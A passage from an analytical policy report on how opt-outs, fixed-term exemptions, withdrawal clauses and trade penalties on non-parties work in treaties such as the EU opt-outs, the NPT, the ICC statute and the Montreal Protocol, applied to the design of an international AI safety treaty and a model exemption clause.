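The study measured attitudes, not whether any opt-out ended. Over the whole period, Danes and Swedes came to want faster integration, despite their countries' many opt-outs. A two-year dip is compatible with a slow change in the other direction.

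Two other studies that Malang and Schraff describe found that opt-outs can improve people's view of the EU. Trust in the EU rose when a country obtained an exemption it had asked for, and Danish Eurosceptics considered the EU more democratic after the 2015 referendum. These findings need not conflict, because people can think better of the EU after their country wins an exemption and still not want to take part in the policy it covers. The evidence is a good reason not to expect an opt-out to win over a sceptical public, but it is much weaker support for the claim that the clause makes exclusion permanent. Sweden has no right to refuse the euro, yet it has stayed out for as long as Denmark, which has an opt-out.

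### How staying out could become self-reinforcing

Even if the original wish explains most lasting opt-outs, a clause could strengthen that wish in several ways.

**Habit.** People may come to regard their country's opt-out as normal. Winzen and Schimmelfennig, in *National Differentiation Experience and Citizen Support for Differentiated Integration*, tested whether living with opt-outs shapes citizens' opinions of them. According to Malang and Schraff, a survey in 14 countries found that people who had lived with opt-outs were more likely to prefer permanent exemptions to a system in which every country moves towards the same rules at its own speed. Because the survey covered only one point in time, it can't show whether experience shaped these preferences or the other way round.

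**Domestic interests.** Groups that gain from an exemption will defend it. In Norway, these include whalers and their coastal towns. Political parties can also build their appeal on an opt-out. Malang and Schraff suggest that once a country has one, parties may stop debating whether special terms are desirable and instead compete over who can negotiate them best. A state that exempted its AI developers from a limit on training would soon have investors, employees and perhaps generals with a stake in keeping the exemption.

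A state usually has little say over rules that do not bind it. Denmark has no vote on the EU justice laws it is exempt from, so the other members can write them without considering Danish concerns. The rules may then suit Denmark less each year, which gives it more reason to stay out. This is plausible, but the studies of public opinion did not test it.

An opt-out can become harder to reverse as the other members adopt more rules. When reluctant states step aside, the others find it easier to agree on stricter rules. Suppose an AI treaty adds two testing duties a year, and Sudland opts out of all of them. To join after ten years, Sudland would have to adopt 20 duties at once, while the other members would have spent a decade training staff and building test facilities. Joining would cost Sudland more than it would have at the start, even if it no longer objected to testing.

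A widening gap can also lead an outsider to join, if the members have something it wants. Ending the defence opt-out appealed to Danes once European defence cooperation seemed more valuable. The effect depends on whether members can keep the benefits to themselves. They can withhold shared software for testing models, but if their restraint makes a global disaster less likely, countries that did nothing are safer too. Many of the benefits of an AI safety regime reach outsiders in this way, so its drafters shouldn't expect outsiders to join simply because the regime works.

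### Signs of a lasting opt-out

| What to examine | Suggests that it will last | Suggests that it will pass |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for it | An objection on principle | A shortage of money, staff or time |
| The subject | Defence, policing, currency or another core state power | A technical or commercial rule |
| What must happen for it to end | The exempt state must take a difficult step, such as holding a referendum | It expires, or a simple decision can end it |
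| How much the state uses it | An industry or agency depends on it | It exists mainly on paper |
| The cost of staying out | Low, perhaps because of side agreements | High, rising and visible to voters |
| New rules on the same subject | The state stays out of each one | The state joins some of them voluntarily |

The state's reason for opting out and the subject of the opt-out are the best-supported signs, because they come from data on thousands of EU laws and dozens of treaty exemptions. The other signs rest on a handful of cases. Anyone assessing an opt-out should also check how the state behaves after getting it. If Norland says it can't yet test AI models because it has no qualified staff, it should be hiring some. If it has a working institute five years later and still declines to test, its real reason has changed, as happened with the euro in Poland and the Czech Republic.

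These signs show what is likely, but they can't be used to predict shocks. In 2021 the Danish defence opt-out looked permanent by most of them, since it concerned a core state power, had survived for 28 years and could be ended only by a referendum. Danes voted to end it in 2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. A serious AI accident could change opinion just as quickly, although the Danish votes suggest that a state would give up an opt-out more readily if it kept some control over what it joined.

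### How far this applies to companies

The EU studies measured national identity, public opinion and party manifestos, none of which has a close equivalent in a company. A chief executive can sign a code that the company refused to sign the year before, and a new owner or a large customer can force the change. Habit is probably a weaker obstacle for a company than for an electorate, so a developer should find it easier than a state to reverse either a refusal or a commitment it has signed.

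A developer that designs its products and internal procedures without regard to a code will find the code more expensive to adopt later, especially if the signatories keep adding to it. If signatories help write the updates, a company outside the code also loses a chance to shape them. Whether an opt-out lasts also depends on whether the company is unable to comply or objects to the rules. A start-up without a safety team may sign once it can afford one, whereas a large developer that thinks the rules are wrong isn't held back by a lack of resources.

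The selection problem is at least as serious for companies. Developers that would have to change their practices to comply with a code have more reason to refuse it than those that already meet most of its requirements. If the companies that refused went on to have more accidents, this would not prove that signing made the others safer. The EU datasets cover only states, and AI codes are too recent to have produced a comparable record for companies.

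## Writing the end date, the review and the way back in

Drafters can't change a state's reasons for wanting an exemption, which largely determine whether the exemption lasts, but they can decide what happens if nobody acts. If the exemption continues until someone ends it, its opponents have to find the votes and political will to end it. If it expires on a set date, its beneficiary has to find them to renew it. The side that has to act usually loses, because the other side can win by delaying the decision.

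| How the exemption ends | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | Whoever wants it to end | It continues |
| Fixed term | The beneficiary, if it wants more time | It ends |
| Renewal by vote | The beneficiary, which needs enough supporters | It ends |
| Expiry on an event | Whoever controls the event or has to prove it | It continues until the event happens |
| Right to join rule by rule | The exempt state, once for each rule | The state stays outside |

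### No end date

Denmark's EU opt-outs have no end date, so Danish governments that wanted to change them had to win a referendum each time, and they lost two out of three.

Parties can also remove an end date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its exemption for five nuclear-armed states, took effect in 1970 for 25 years. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, as Helfer notes. They could have chosen another fixed period, giving the states without nuclear weapons another chance to demand disarmament in exchange for renewal. Instead they accepted promises and a stronger system of reviews every five years. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, and the five states kept their exemption. A review is a weak substitute for an end date if the exemption continues whatever the reviewers conclude.

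### A fixed term

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave offences. Under Article 124 of its statute, a state that joins can declare that for seven years it does not accept the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory. The Court can still try the other offences, and the article doesn't provide for renewal.

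France and Colombia made this declaration when they joined. France withdrew its declaration in 2008, about a year early, and Colombia's ran out in 2009. Both stayed in the Court. To get more time, either would have had to persuade the other members to amend the statute.

The members voted in 2015 to delete Article 124, but the deletion takes effect only after seven-eighths of them ratify it. The article was therefore still available when Ukraine ratified the statute in 2024. Ukraine used it to exclude war crimes by its own nationals but not those committed by others on its territory, and it is unclear whether the article permits such a one-sided declaration.

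Two completed cases are too few to show that fixed terms generally work. They do show that acts committed during an exemption can stay exempt after it ends, which drafters could overlook. The Court still has no jurisdiction over war crimes committed in Colombia before November 2009, because the end of the exemption was not retroactive. Under an AI treaty, a developer could likewise train a dangerous model while its home state was exempt and keep using it afterwards, unless the treaty applied its rules to existing models once the exemption ended.

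The EU's AI Act applies to existing general-purpose models but gives them more time to comply. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before that day have until 2 August 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a law known as the Omnibus, but did not change the timetable for these models, according to the National Law Review.

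Developers get this extra time without applying for it. A model released on 1 August 2025 got two years, while one released a day later got none. A cut-off like this gives developers a reason to rush releases, and some of the exempt models will probably be out of use before the rules apply to them. Drafters can reduce the rush by choosing a cut-off date that has already passed when they announce the rule.

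The Omnibus also shows that a fixed date can move. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. There was a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But companies that had prepared on time gained little, and others may now expect the next deadline to move too.

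The EU allowed much less time for one duty. Generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Four months may be enough to add a marker, but setting up a testing institute could take years. The length of an exemption should depend on how long the state or company needs to comply.

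### Renewal by vote

The United States did not join the International Criminal Court, and in 2002 it threatened to block UN peacekeeping missions unless the Security Council shielded their personnel from prosecution. That July the Council adopted resolution 1422, asking the Court to refrain for twelve months from investigating or prosecuting personnel from non-party states for acts connected with UN operations. The Council also said it intended to renew the request every July for as long as necessary.

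Each renewal needed nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto. In June 2003 twelve members voted for renewal, while France, Germany and Syria abstained. A year later, photographs had emerged showing American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had urged the Council not to renew. The United States could not find enough votes and withdrew its proposal, so the exemption lapsed at the end of June 2004 without anyone having to vote against it.

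If resolution 1422 had lasted until the Council repealed it, the United States could have kept the exemption indefinitely by vetoing any repeal. Because the exemption had to be renewed, any permanent member could end it by vetoing the renewal.

The lapse did not bring the United States into the Court. As an alternative, the United States negotiated bilateral agreements in which other governments promised not to hand Americans over to the Court (Helfer 2005, *Exiting Treaties*). Ending an exemption restores the common rule only for those whom the rule can otherwise reach.

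Renewal rules can also favour the beneficiary. The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the U.S. Senate, would let companies apply for waivers of federal regulations to test or sell AI products. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme. A waiver would last two years, and a company could request up to four two-year renewals, for a maximum of ten years. The office's director "shall grant" each renewal unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken its agreement and can't correct the problem.

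An official who wanted to end a waiver would therefore have to establish one of those grounds, while the company would only have to ask. The first application works similarly. An agency has 90 days to decide whether to waive its own rule and can request 30 more. If it misses the deadline, the director presumes that it does not object, so a short-staffed agency could have its rule waived because it fell behind. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the director, who can approve the waiver anyway.

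As conditions of a waiver, the bill would require companies to report harmful incidents within 72 hours, file regular reports and warn consumers about the risks. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages. The director could revoke a waiver if a company broke its agreement and did not fix the problem within 30 days. But each year the director would also recommend that Congress repeal or amend regulations that companies had operated safely without. Congress would consider these recommendations under a faster procedure, so a temporary waiver for one company could lead to a permanent change in the rules for all companies.

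Supporters of the bill point out that more than fifty countries have similar programmes for financial technology, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. Critics think it goes much further than those programmes, and the Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* (2026) calls it an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation".

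Congress Docket's *SANDBOX Act* lists no action on the bill since 10 September 2025, when Cruz introduced it and it was referred to a Senate committee. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Cruz is a Republican, so a new version would be harder to pass. A narrower proposal in another bill, the CLARITY Act, would let companies obtain exemptions from consumer-protection laws for AI in financial services. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026) opposes it.

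Legislators can put an end date on safety rules as well as on exemptions from them. A June 2026 House draft would have required independent audits of the largest AI developers and stopped states from regulating how developers build models. Both provisions would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The deadline would have given both supporters of audits and opponents of state regulation a reason to negotiate before it passed. The sponsors later moved the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they are rewriting so that stronger state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

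### Expiry on an event

An exemption can also end when a specified event happens, such as a developer passing a size threshold. This avoids guessing how long the exemption should last, but it works badly if the beneficiary controls the event. Sweden has kept its derogation from the euro for decades by never joining the exchange-rate mechanism.

Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system already in use when the rules begin to apply generally stays exempt until someone significantly changes its design. The Omnibus clarified who benefits from this provision, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A developer can keep the exemption by leaving an old system alone, even if an update would make it safer. Regulators who want to end the exemption may have to argue about whether a change was "significant".

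An event that outsiders can observe is better, such as the opening of a testing institute or the release of a model above a stated size. Drafters should also add a final date in case the event never happens. The original AI Act did this for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which had to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changed them.

### A right to join rule by rule

Ireland's protocol on EU justice law lets it take part in new measures one at a time. After the Commission presents a proposal, Ireland has three months to announce that it will help adopt it. If it misses that deadline, it can ask to join after the others have adopted the measure. Ireland has to act each time, but each decision is small, and no other member can force it to accept the whole field at once.

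The protocol also covers amendments to measures Ireland has already joined. If Ireland stays out of an amendment and the Council finds that this makes the measure unworkable for the other members, the Council can urge Ireland to join the new version. If Ireland doesn't do so within two months, the old version normally stops applying to it.

An AI treaty could use the same rule for shared testing standards. The rule would be dangerous for a cap on training, because a state could escape the old cap by refusing the new one. For duties like this, the old version should bind the state until it accepts the new one.

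### Notice, withdrawal and return

A state that loses its exemption may leave the treaty. Helfer reports that 60 per cent of a random sample of 142 treaties had an exit clause. Human-rights agreements almost always had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most of the sampled treaties were bilateral, so the figure may differ for treaties with many parties.

The usual notice period for leaving a treaty is twelve or six months. One study that Helfer describes found longer periods in treaties whose members are strongly tempted to cheat. Most withdrawal clauses don't require a reason, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. The leaving state must obey the treaty until the period ends, and it remains responsible for earlier breaches. The other members cannot stop it from leaving, but they have some time to persuade it to stay or prepare for its absence.

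States do use these clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, from only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties he examined.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a shorter notice period than most. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it judges for itself whether they justify leaving.

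North Korea gave notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, while the International Atomic Energy Agency was demanding access to two suspected nuclear-waste sites. It suspended the notice in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it said it was ending the suspension and that only one day of the notice period remained. The other parties never agreed on whether it had lawfully left. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

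An AI treaty could prevent North Korea's manoeuvre by providing that a suspended withdrawal notice lapses, so that the state must start again with a full notice period. It could also delay withdrawal while inspectors investigate a suspected breach. Similarly, under the Geneva Conventions, a state that announces its withdrawal during a war remains bound until peace. A new notice rule would not solve the harder problem that a departing state keeps the equipment and knowledge it acquired as a member.

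Article XV of the draft superintelligence treaty accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is meant to deal with a leaving state's equipment. The article borrows the "extraordinary events" test but requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the state must help the treaty's agency certify that the state will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or disable them permanently. After leaving, it would still be subject to the treaty's "Protective Actions" if credible evidence showed that it was developing superintelligence.

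A duty that continues after withdrawal is not unusual. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. A state that joined the superintelligence treaty would have accepted the continuing duties in advance, so those duties would have a better legal basis than duties imposed on a state that never joined.

The practical objection is more serious. A state that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would not want to give up its chips first. Article XV requires cooperation during the notice period but does not make withdrawal depend on the agency's certificate, so the state could refuse, wait out the year and leave in breach. Drafters could make withdrawal take effect only after certification, but this would give the agency considerable power over members, and some governments would probably refuse to join on those terms.

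States also use withdrawal to renegotiate their own terms. Iceland returned to the whaling convention with a reservation to the moratorium, and Trinidad and Tobago rejoined a complaints procedure with a reservation about death-row prisoners. A treaty should therefore specify whether a returning state can claim a new exemption.

### An illustrative model clause

The invented clause below gives a state time to build a testing institute before it must test its developers' models. It assumes that the treaty forbids reservations to the testing duty in Article 7, and that none of the state's developers is close to the most capable models. It does not exempt anyone from a cap on dangerous training.

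> **1. Term.** When it joins, a party may exempt itself for three years from the duty in Article 7 to test models before release. The exemption then ends unless the parties extend it under paragraph 4. Once it ends, Article 7 applies to every model still in use. The exemption does not cover duties the parties adopt later.

The party has to seek an extension if it wants more time, and its developers can't keep untested models in use after the exemption ends. This provision could fail if the parties amend the treaty shortly before the deadline, as the EU did with its high-risk rules. A powerful state might also threaten to leave the treaty unless they amend it.

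> **2. Conditions.** The party must publish a plan for creating a testing institute. The exemption ends at once if a developer established in the party's territory trains a model above the Annex A limit, at home or abroad. It ends after 90 days' notice from the Secretariat if the party has stopped following its plan and has not resumed it.

The limit in Annex A ends the exemption before the party's developers catch up with the leaders. The words "at home or abroad" cover a developer that rents computing power in another country. However, the Secretariat may not learn that a developer has passed the limit, and the limit will need updating as training methods improve. A party could also formally meet its plan by opening an institute with no qualified staff.

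> **3. Reporting.** Every six months, the party must report to the other parties on its developers' largest models and its progress with the plan. It must report any serious incident within 72 hours of learning of it. If a report is more than 30 days late, the exemption is suspended until the report arrives.

In the SANDBOX Act, the 72 hours run from the incident, so the deadline could pass before the company discovered it. This clause counts them from when the party learns of the incident, which gives a government some reason not to investigate too closely. Suspension is also a clumsy penalty. A party without a testing institute can't start testing immediately, so it would have to halt its developers' releases or break the treaty.

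> **4. Review.** At least six months before the exemption ends, an independent panel must publish its view on whether the party can now carry out the tests. The parties may extend the exemption once, for up to two years, by a two-thirds majority. The exempt party has no vote.

If Sudland joined on 1 January 2028, its exemption would run until the end of 2030. The panel would have to report by the end of June 2030, and even with an extension Sudland would have to start testing by January 2033. If the parties could not agree, the exemption would end on the original date. The review could still fail if several exempt parties voted for one another's extensions. It could also fail if one-third of the parties blocked an extension for a state that had made an honest effort and was nearly ready.

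> **5. Re-entry.** The party may give up the exemption at any time by written notice. The other parties must then give it access to their shared testing tools. A party that has given up or lost its exemption may not claim another, nor may a state that leaves the treaty and rejoins.

Sudland can accept the testing duty without a conference or new negotiations, and it benefits from doing so. The ban on second exemptions prevents a state from leaving and rejoining to restart the three years. But the ban might lead a cautious government to keep its exemption for the full term in case it needs the time. It could also keep out a former member that would return only on special terms. If the parties waived the ban for that state, others would have a reason to leave and ask for the same.

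## Setting what outsiders owe and what they lose

An opt-out clause can set terms only for states that join the treaty. A state that does not join has no exemption to lose and no treaty duties to breach, because treaties bind only states that consent to them. Members' two ways to influence it are to rely on the few international rules that bind states without their consent and to withhold trade, technology and other benefits until it joins.

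### Custom and the persistent objector

Customary international law consists of rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. Foreign diplomats, for example, had immunity from arrest long before a treaty gave it to them. States do not sign or ratify customary rules, and a state that says nothing while a rule forms will normally have to follow it.

A state can escape a customary rule by objecting openly and consistently while the rule is forming. Lawyers call this the persistent objector rule, though some dispute that it exists. In a 1951 case about Norwegian fishing limits, Britain argued that a state could not draw a boundary line longer than ten miles across the mouth of a bay. The International Court of Justice found no such general rule, and added that the rule would not have applied to Norway because Norway had always opposed it. A state cannot use persistent objection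 to escape a few fundamental prohibitions, such as those on genocide and slavery.

A state that objects only after a customary rule has formed gets no protection, even if it had not taken up the activity before then. Suppose that by 2035 custom requires outside testing of the most powerful AI models, and Sudland's first large laboratory opens in 2040. The rule would bind Sudland even though it had no reason to object before 2035. A government that wants to keep its options open should therefore object to emerging AI rules even if it has no AI industry yet.

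In *Withdrawing from International Custom*, Bradley and Gulati challenge the ban on later opt-outs, which they call the "Mandatory View". They find it odd that a state can leave many treaties by giving notice but can never leave a customary rule, especially because lawyers often use treaties as evidence of custom. They also argue that the persistent objector rule undermines the ban. If states may exempt themselves by objecting while a rule is forming, because law depends on their consent, it is unclear why their consent stops mattering once the rule has formed.

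Bradley and Gulati argue that several leading writers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and the early US Supreme Court, thought states could withdraw from some customary rules. The stricter view, that states could not withdraw, took over around the height of European imperialism. Bradley and Gulati suggest that it may have served to bind new states to rules that a few Western powers had already settled. Many countries without advanced AI could likewise object to being bound by rules written in Washington, Beijing and Brussels.

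If states could withdraw from customary rules, they would have to do so publicly, which might be better than quiet violation. Governments might also be more willing to join an AI treaty if they did not fear that its rules would become custom they could not leave. But Bradley and Gulati accept that there are arguments for restricting withdrawal in some areas, and the grounds they examine include harm to other states. A limit on dangerous AI training would be a strong candidate for a rule with restricted withdrawal. The proposal to allow withdrawal is also a minority position, so a government should assume for now that it can't withdraw from a customary rule.

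No customary rule on training powerful AI exists yet, because states have neither a common practice nor a shared belief that the law requires one. But outsiders have an older, more general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm other states. If Sudland knew that a laboratory's AI agents were attacking Norland's hospitals and did nothing, it could be responsible whether or not it had joined a treaty. This duty requires reasonable care, but not licences, inspections or a cap on training.

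### Duties from the Security Council

The UN Security Council can create duties for every UN member much faster than customary international law can. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a member that has not joined a particular treaty has still consented in advance to those decisions.

The Council used this power in resolution 1540 of April 2004, after investigators exposed a Pakistani scientist's network for selling nuclear technology. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard related materials and to control their export. These duties apply to India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the resolution does not require them to give up their own weapons. Pakistan, then an elected member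 of the Council, doubted that fifteen states should legislate for the rest, though it voted in favour.

A Security Council resolution on AI, modelled on Resolution 1540, could require every state to stop private developers from training models above a set size without a licence. This would be the most direct way to bind an outsider. However, any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and two of them, the United States and China, have the most advanced developers. The resolution would also leave out government laboratories. The committee that oversees 1540 can review reports and arrange assistance, but it can't punish a state that doesn't enforce its laws.

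The same veto would weaken a treaty that left enforcement to the Security Council. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that parties report suspected development of highly dangerous AI to the Council. The draft treaty has no trade restrictions or other measures aimed at non-parties. If the suspected developer were in a permanent member's territory, that member could block any binding response.

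### Bans on trade with non-parties

Treaty members can stop trading with outsiders without Security Council approval. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals in stages. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties by January 1990, a year after the treaty entered into force. From 1993 they also had to ban exports of the chemicals to non-parties, and imports from non-parties of listed products that contained them, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The parties considered banning imports of goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics, and decided it was impractical.

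A non-party could avoid these bans without joining if it provided data showing that it fully met the treaty's limits and the parties agreed to keep trading with it. The penalty therefore depended on how a country behaved, which made it easier to defend as a measure to protect the ozone layer.

South Korea, which exported many of the affected products, joined in 1992, and accounts of the treaty usually give the trade bans as a main reason. Taiwan could not join because of its disputed status, but it followed the limits to protect its exports. The bans also helped members accept the treaty. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, note that American industry is thought to have supported the protocol partly because it wanted foreign competitors to follow the same rules.

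This evidence consists mostly of individual cases, and countries had other reasons to join besides the trade bans. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for such help. Substitutes for the banned chemicals were also becoming available. Nobody can say precisely how much each of these factors mattered. Because nearly every country joined, the parties also rarely had to impose the trade bans.

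The Chemical Weapons Convention varies its restrictions according to how dangerous a chemical is and how much ordinary industry needs it:

| Chemicals | Transfers to non-parties |
|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons such as sarin, with almost no other use | Banned |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons that have some commercial uses | Banned since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene | Allowed if the receiving government certifies that the use is peaceful |

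These limits gave American chemical companies a reason to lobby for the treaty. Their trade association estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and the Senate approved ratification days before the treaty entered into force in April 1997. The association had an interest in the outcome, and security arguments probably mattered more to many senators. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out of the treaty despite the restrictions. A trade penalty seems to work best on a country whose reasons for staying out are also commercial.

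An AI treaty could grade its restrictions in the same way. Members might refuse to sell outsiders the most advanced AI chips, require a government certificate for less powerful ones, and leave ordinary software unrestricted.

### When a trade penalty makes a treaty grow

International treaties have to be self-enforcing because no world government can compel states to obey them. In a self-enforcing treaty, no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that such a treaty could attract many members only when cooperation gained them little, because larger possible gains also made it more tempting to let others do the work.

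An invented example with ten similar countries shows why. A country that restrains its AI developers pays $2.5 billion, and all ten countries, including itself, gain $1 billion each in safety. Universal restraint would leave every country $7.5 billion better off, but a country that acted alone would lose $1.5 billion. Three countries would profit from a treaty, because each would gain $3 billion and pay $2.5 billion. None of the three would leave, since the other two would then stop restraining their developers. A fourth country would gain $3 billion by staying out, but only $1.5 billion after costs by joining, so the treaty would stop at three members.

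Now suppose that members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each broken trading relationship costs both countries $0.5 billion. The table gives the choice facing one more country, in billions of dollars:

| Members already in | Stay out, no trade ban | Join, no trade ban | Stay out, with trade ban | Join, with trade ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
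| 8 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Without a ban on trade between members and outsiders, staying out is always better once three countries have joined. With four members or fewer, the ban discourages joining, because a new member would lose more trade with the many outsiders than it would save with the few members. With five, the ban reduces the disadvantage of joining, but staying out is still better. Joining becomes the better choice under the ban when more than six countries have joined. Drafters who want to use a trade ban should therefore delay the treaty's entry into force until enough countries have ratified to make joining the better choice.

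In later work on trade sanctions, Barrett similarly concluded that a credible threat to stop trade can sustain full cooperation. Such a threat is hard to make credible because a ban also hurts the countries that impose it. The Montreal Protocol's members had their own reason to carry out the threat, because trade with outsiders would have let factories move abroad and continue producing. Members of an AI treaty would have a similar reason to refuse chips to an outsider that was training dangerous models, but less reason to stop buying unrelated goods such as cars from it.

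William Nordhaus, another economist, applied the idea to global warming in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his proposed club would charge at least a set price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled the choices of 15 regions and found that no stable club formed without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of about 5 per cent was needed for nearly full participation, and at $100 even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region.

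These results depend on the model's estimates of trade and climate damage, and they assume that outsiders do not retaliate with their own tariffs. Still, they suggest that a small penalty can persuade countries to accept a moderate obligation but not a very demanding one. Incident reporting costs a developer little, so the loss of a few export contracts might outweigh it. A cap on training could deprive a country of the lead in what its government considers the most important technology of the century, and a tariff of a few per cent would be unlikely to persuade that government to accept one.

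### What trade law allows

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members from treating one member's products worse than another's. A ban on AI products from countries outside a safety treaty would do this, so it would need an exception. How far these rules apply to AI is unsettled, but Trager and colleagues assume they apply and argue that the exceptions would cover well-designed restrictions.

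The WTO agreements on goods and services allow measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as disguised protectionism. WTO panels judge necessity by asking how important the aim is, how much the measure contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. A separate exception lets a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security. The WTO agreement on technical rules favours measures based on international standards, which an international AI organisation could supply.

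Trager and colleagues think that restrictions would probably pass the necessity test if they were effective, but this is a favourable reading by people defending their own proposal. A government challenging an import ban could argue that testing each foreign model would restrict trade less than excluding a whole country. The security exception also has limits. In a 2019 case about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, a WTO panel accepted Russia's defence but held that it could review whether the conditions for the exception existed.

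A dispute about shrimp is perhaps the closest precedent. The United States banned shrimp imports from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States applied it, because the United States had required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, had negotiated seriously with only some of them, and had excluded shrimp from uncertified countries even when caught with turtle-safe nets. The United States then accepted programmes that were comparably effective and made more effort to negotiate, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system.

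An AI treaty that restricts trade should therefore be open to every country, accept different laws that achieve the same level of safety, and give each country a hearing before members exclude it. It should probably also include an exception, like the Montreal Protocol's, for non-parties that meet its standards. A country that loses a WTO dispute can now avoid a final ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has had no judges for several years. This makes restrictions easier to maintain, but also makes it easier for outsiders to retaliate unlawfully.

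### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country had adopted international safety standards and could enforce them on its own developers. The standards might require licences for developers, large data centres and models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The proposal covers civilian AI and leaves military AI to other agreements.

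Participating countries would enforce the organisation's certificates through their trade laws, since the organisation would have no power to punish anyone. They would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to export AI chips to those countries. Similarly, in aviation, a UN agency audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if it finds that the country falls short of the agency's standards. Jurisdictions can already restrict AI products on their own, as the EU does under the AI Act, but shared certificates would let many of them act on the same assessment.

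A country could eventually lose its own certificate if it kept trading freely with uncertified ones. Under most treaties, punishing an outsider takes a new political decision, and each member would rather leave the punishing to others. Under this system the restrictions would apply automatically, and a government could drop them only by persuading the other members to change the rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the system harder to start. They also warn that if an important country left, others might follow until only a weaker version survived, or none. Membership could then fall back below what Barrett calls the tipping point.

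Certification would be expensive for a country with few regulators. The proposal therefore lets a government ask the organisation to monitor its developers while keeping the power to impose penalties itself. This would remove a common excuse for staying out and help distinguish countries that can't comply from those that don't want to.

The evidence for this approach is encouraging but indirect. Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' laws against money laundering and publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022, though Trager and colleagues caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering itself fell. They also cite a large review by Hoffman and colleagues (2022) to argue that linking treaties to trade makes them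 more effective. The review found that treaties about trade and finance usually worked. This finding is weaker support for adding trade penalties to a safety treaty, although the review also found that enforcement mechanisms might help other kinds of treaty.

In practice, customs officers can't stop a model the way they can stop a refrigerator, because a model is a file that anyone can copy or use over the internet. The phrase "supply chains" could also cover a very wide range of goods, since a factory in an uncertified country might have used a local AI system to design a toy or write a contract. Members would do better to restrict only AI services and the products that depend directly on them. The proposal is also harsh on careful developers in badly governed countries, who would lose their foreign customers because of their governments' failings, though they would at least have a strong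 reason to lobby for better laws.

### A draft treaty that denies outsiders the means

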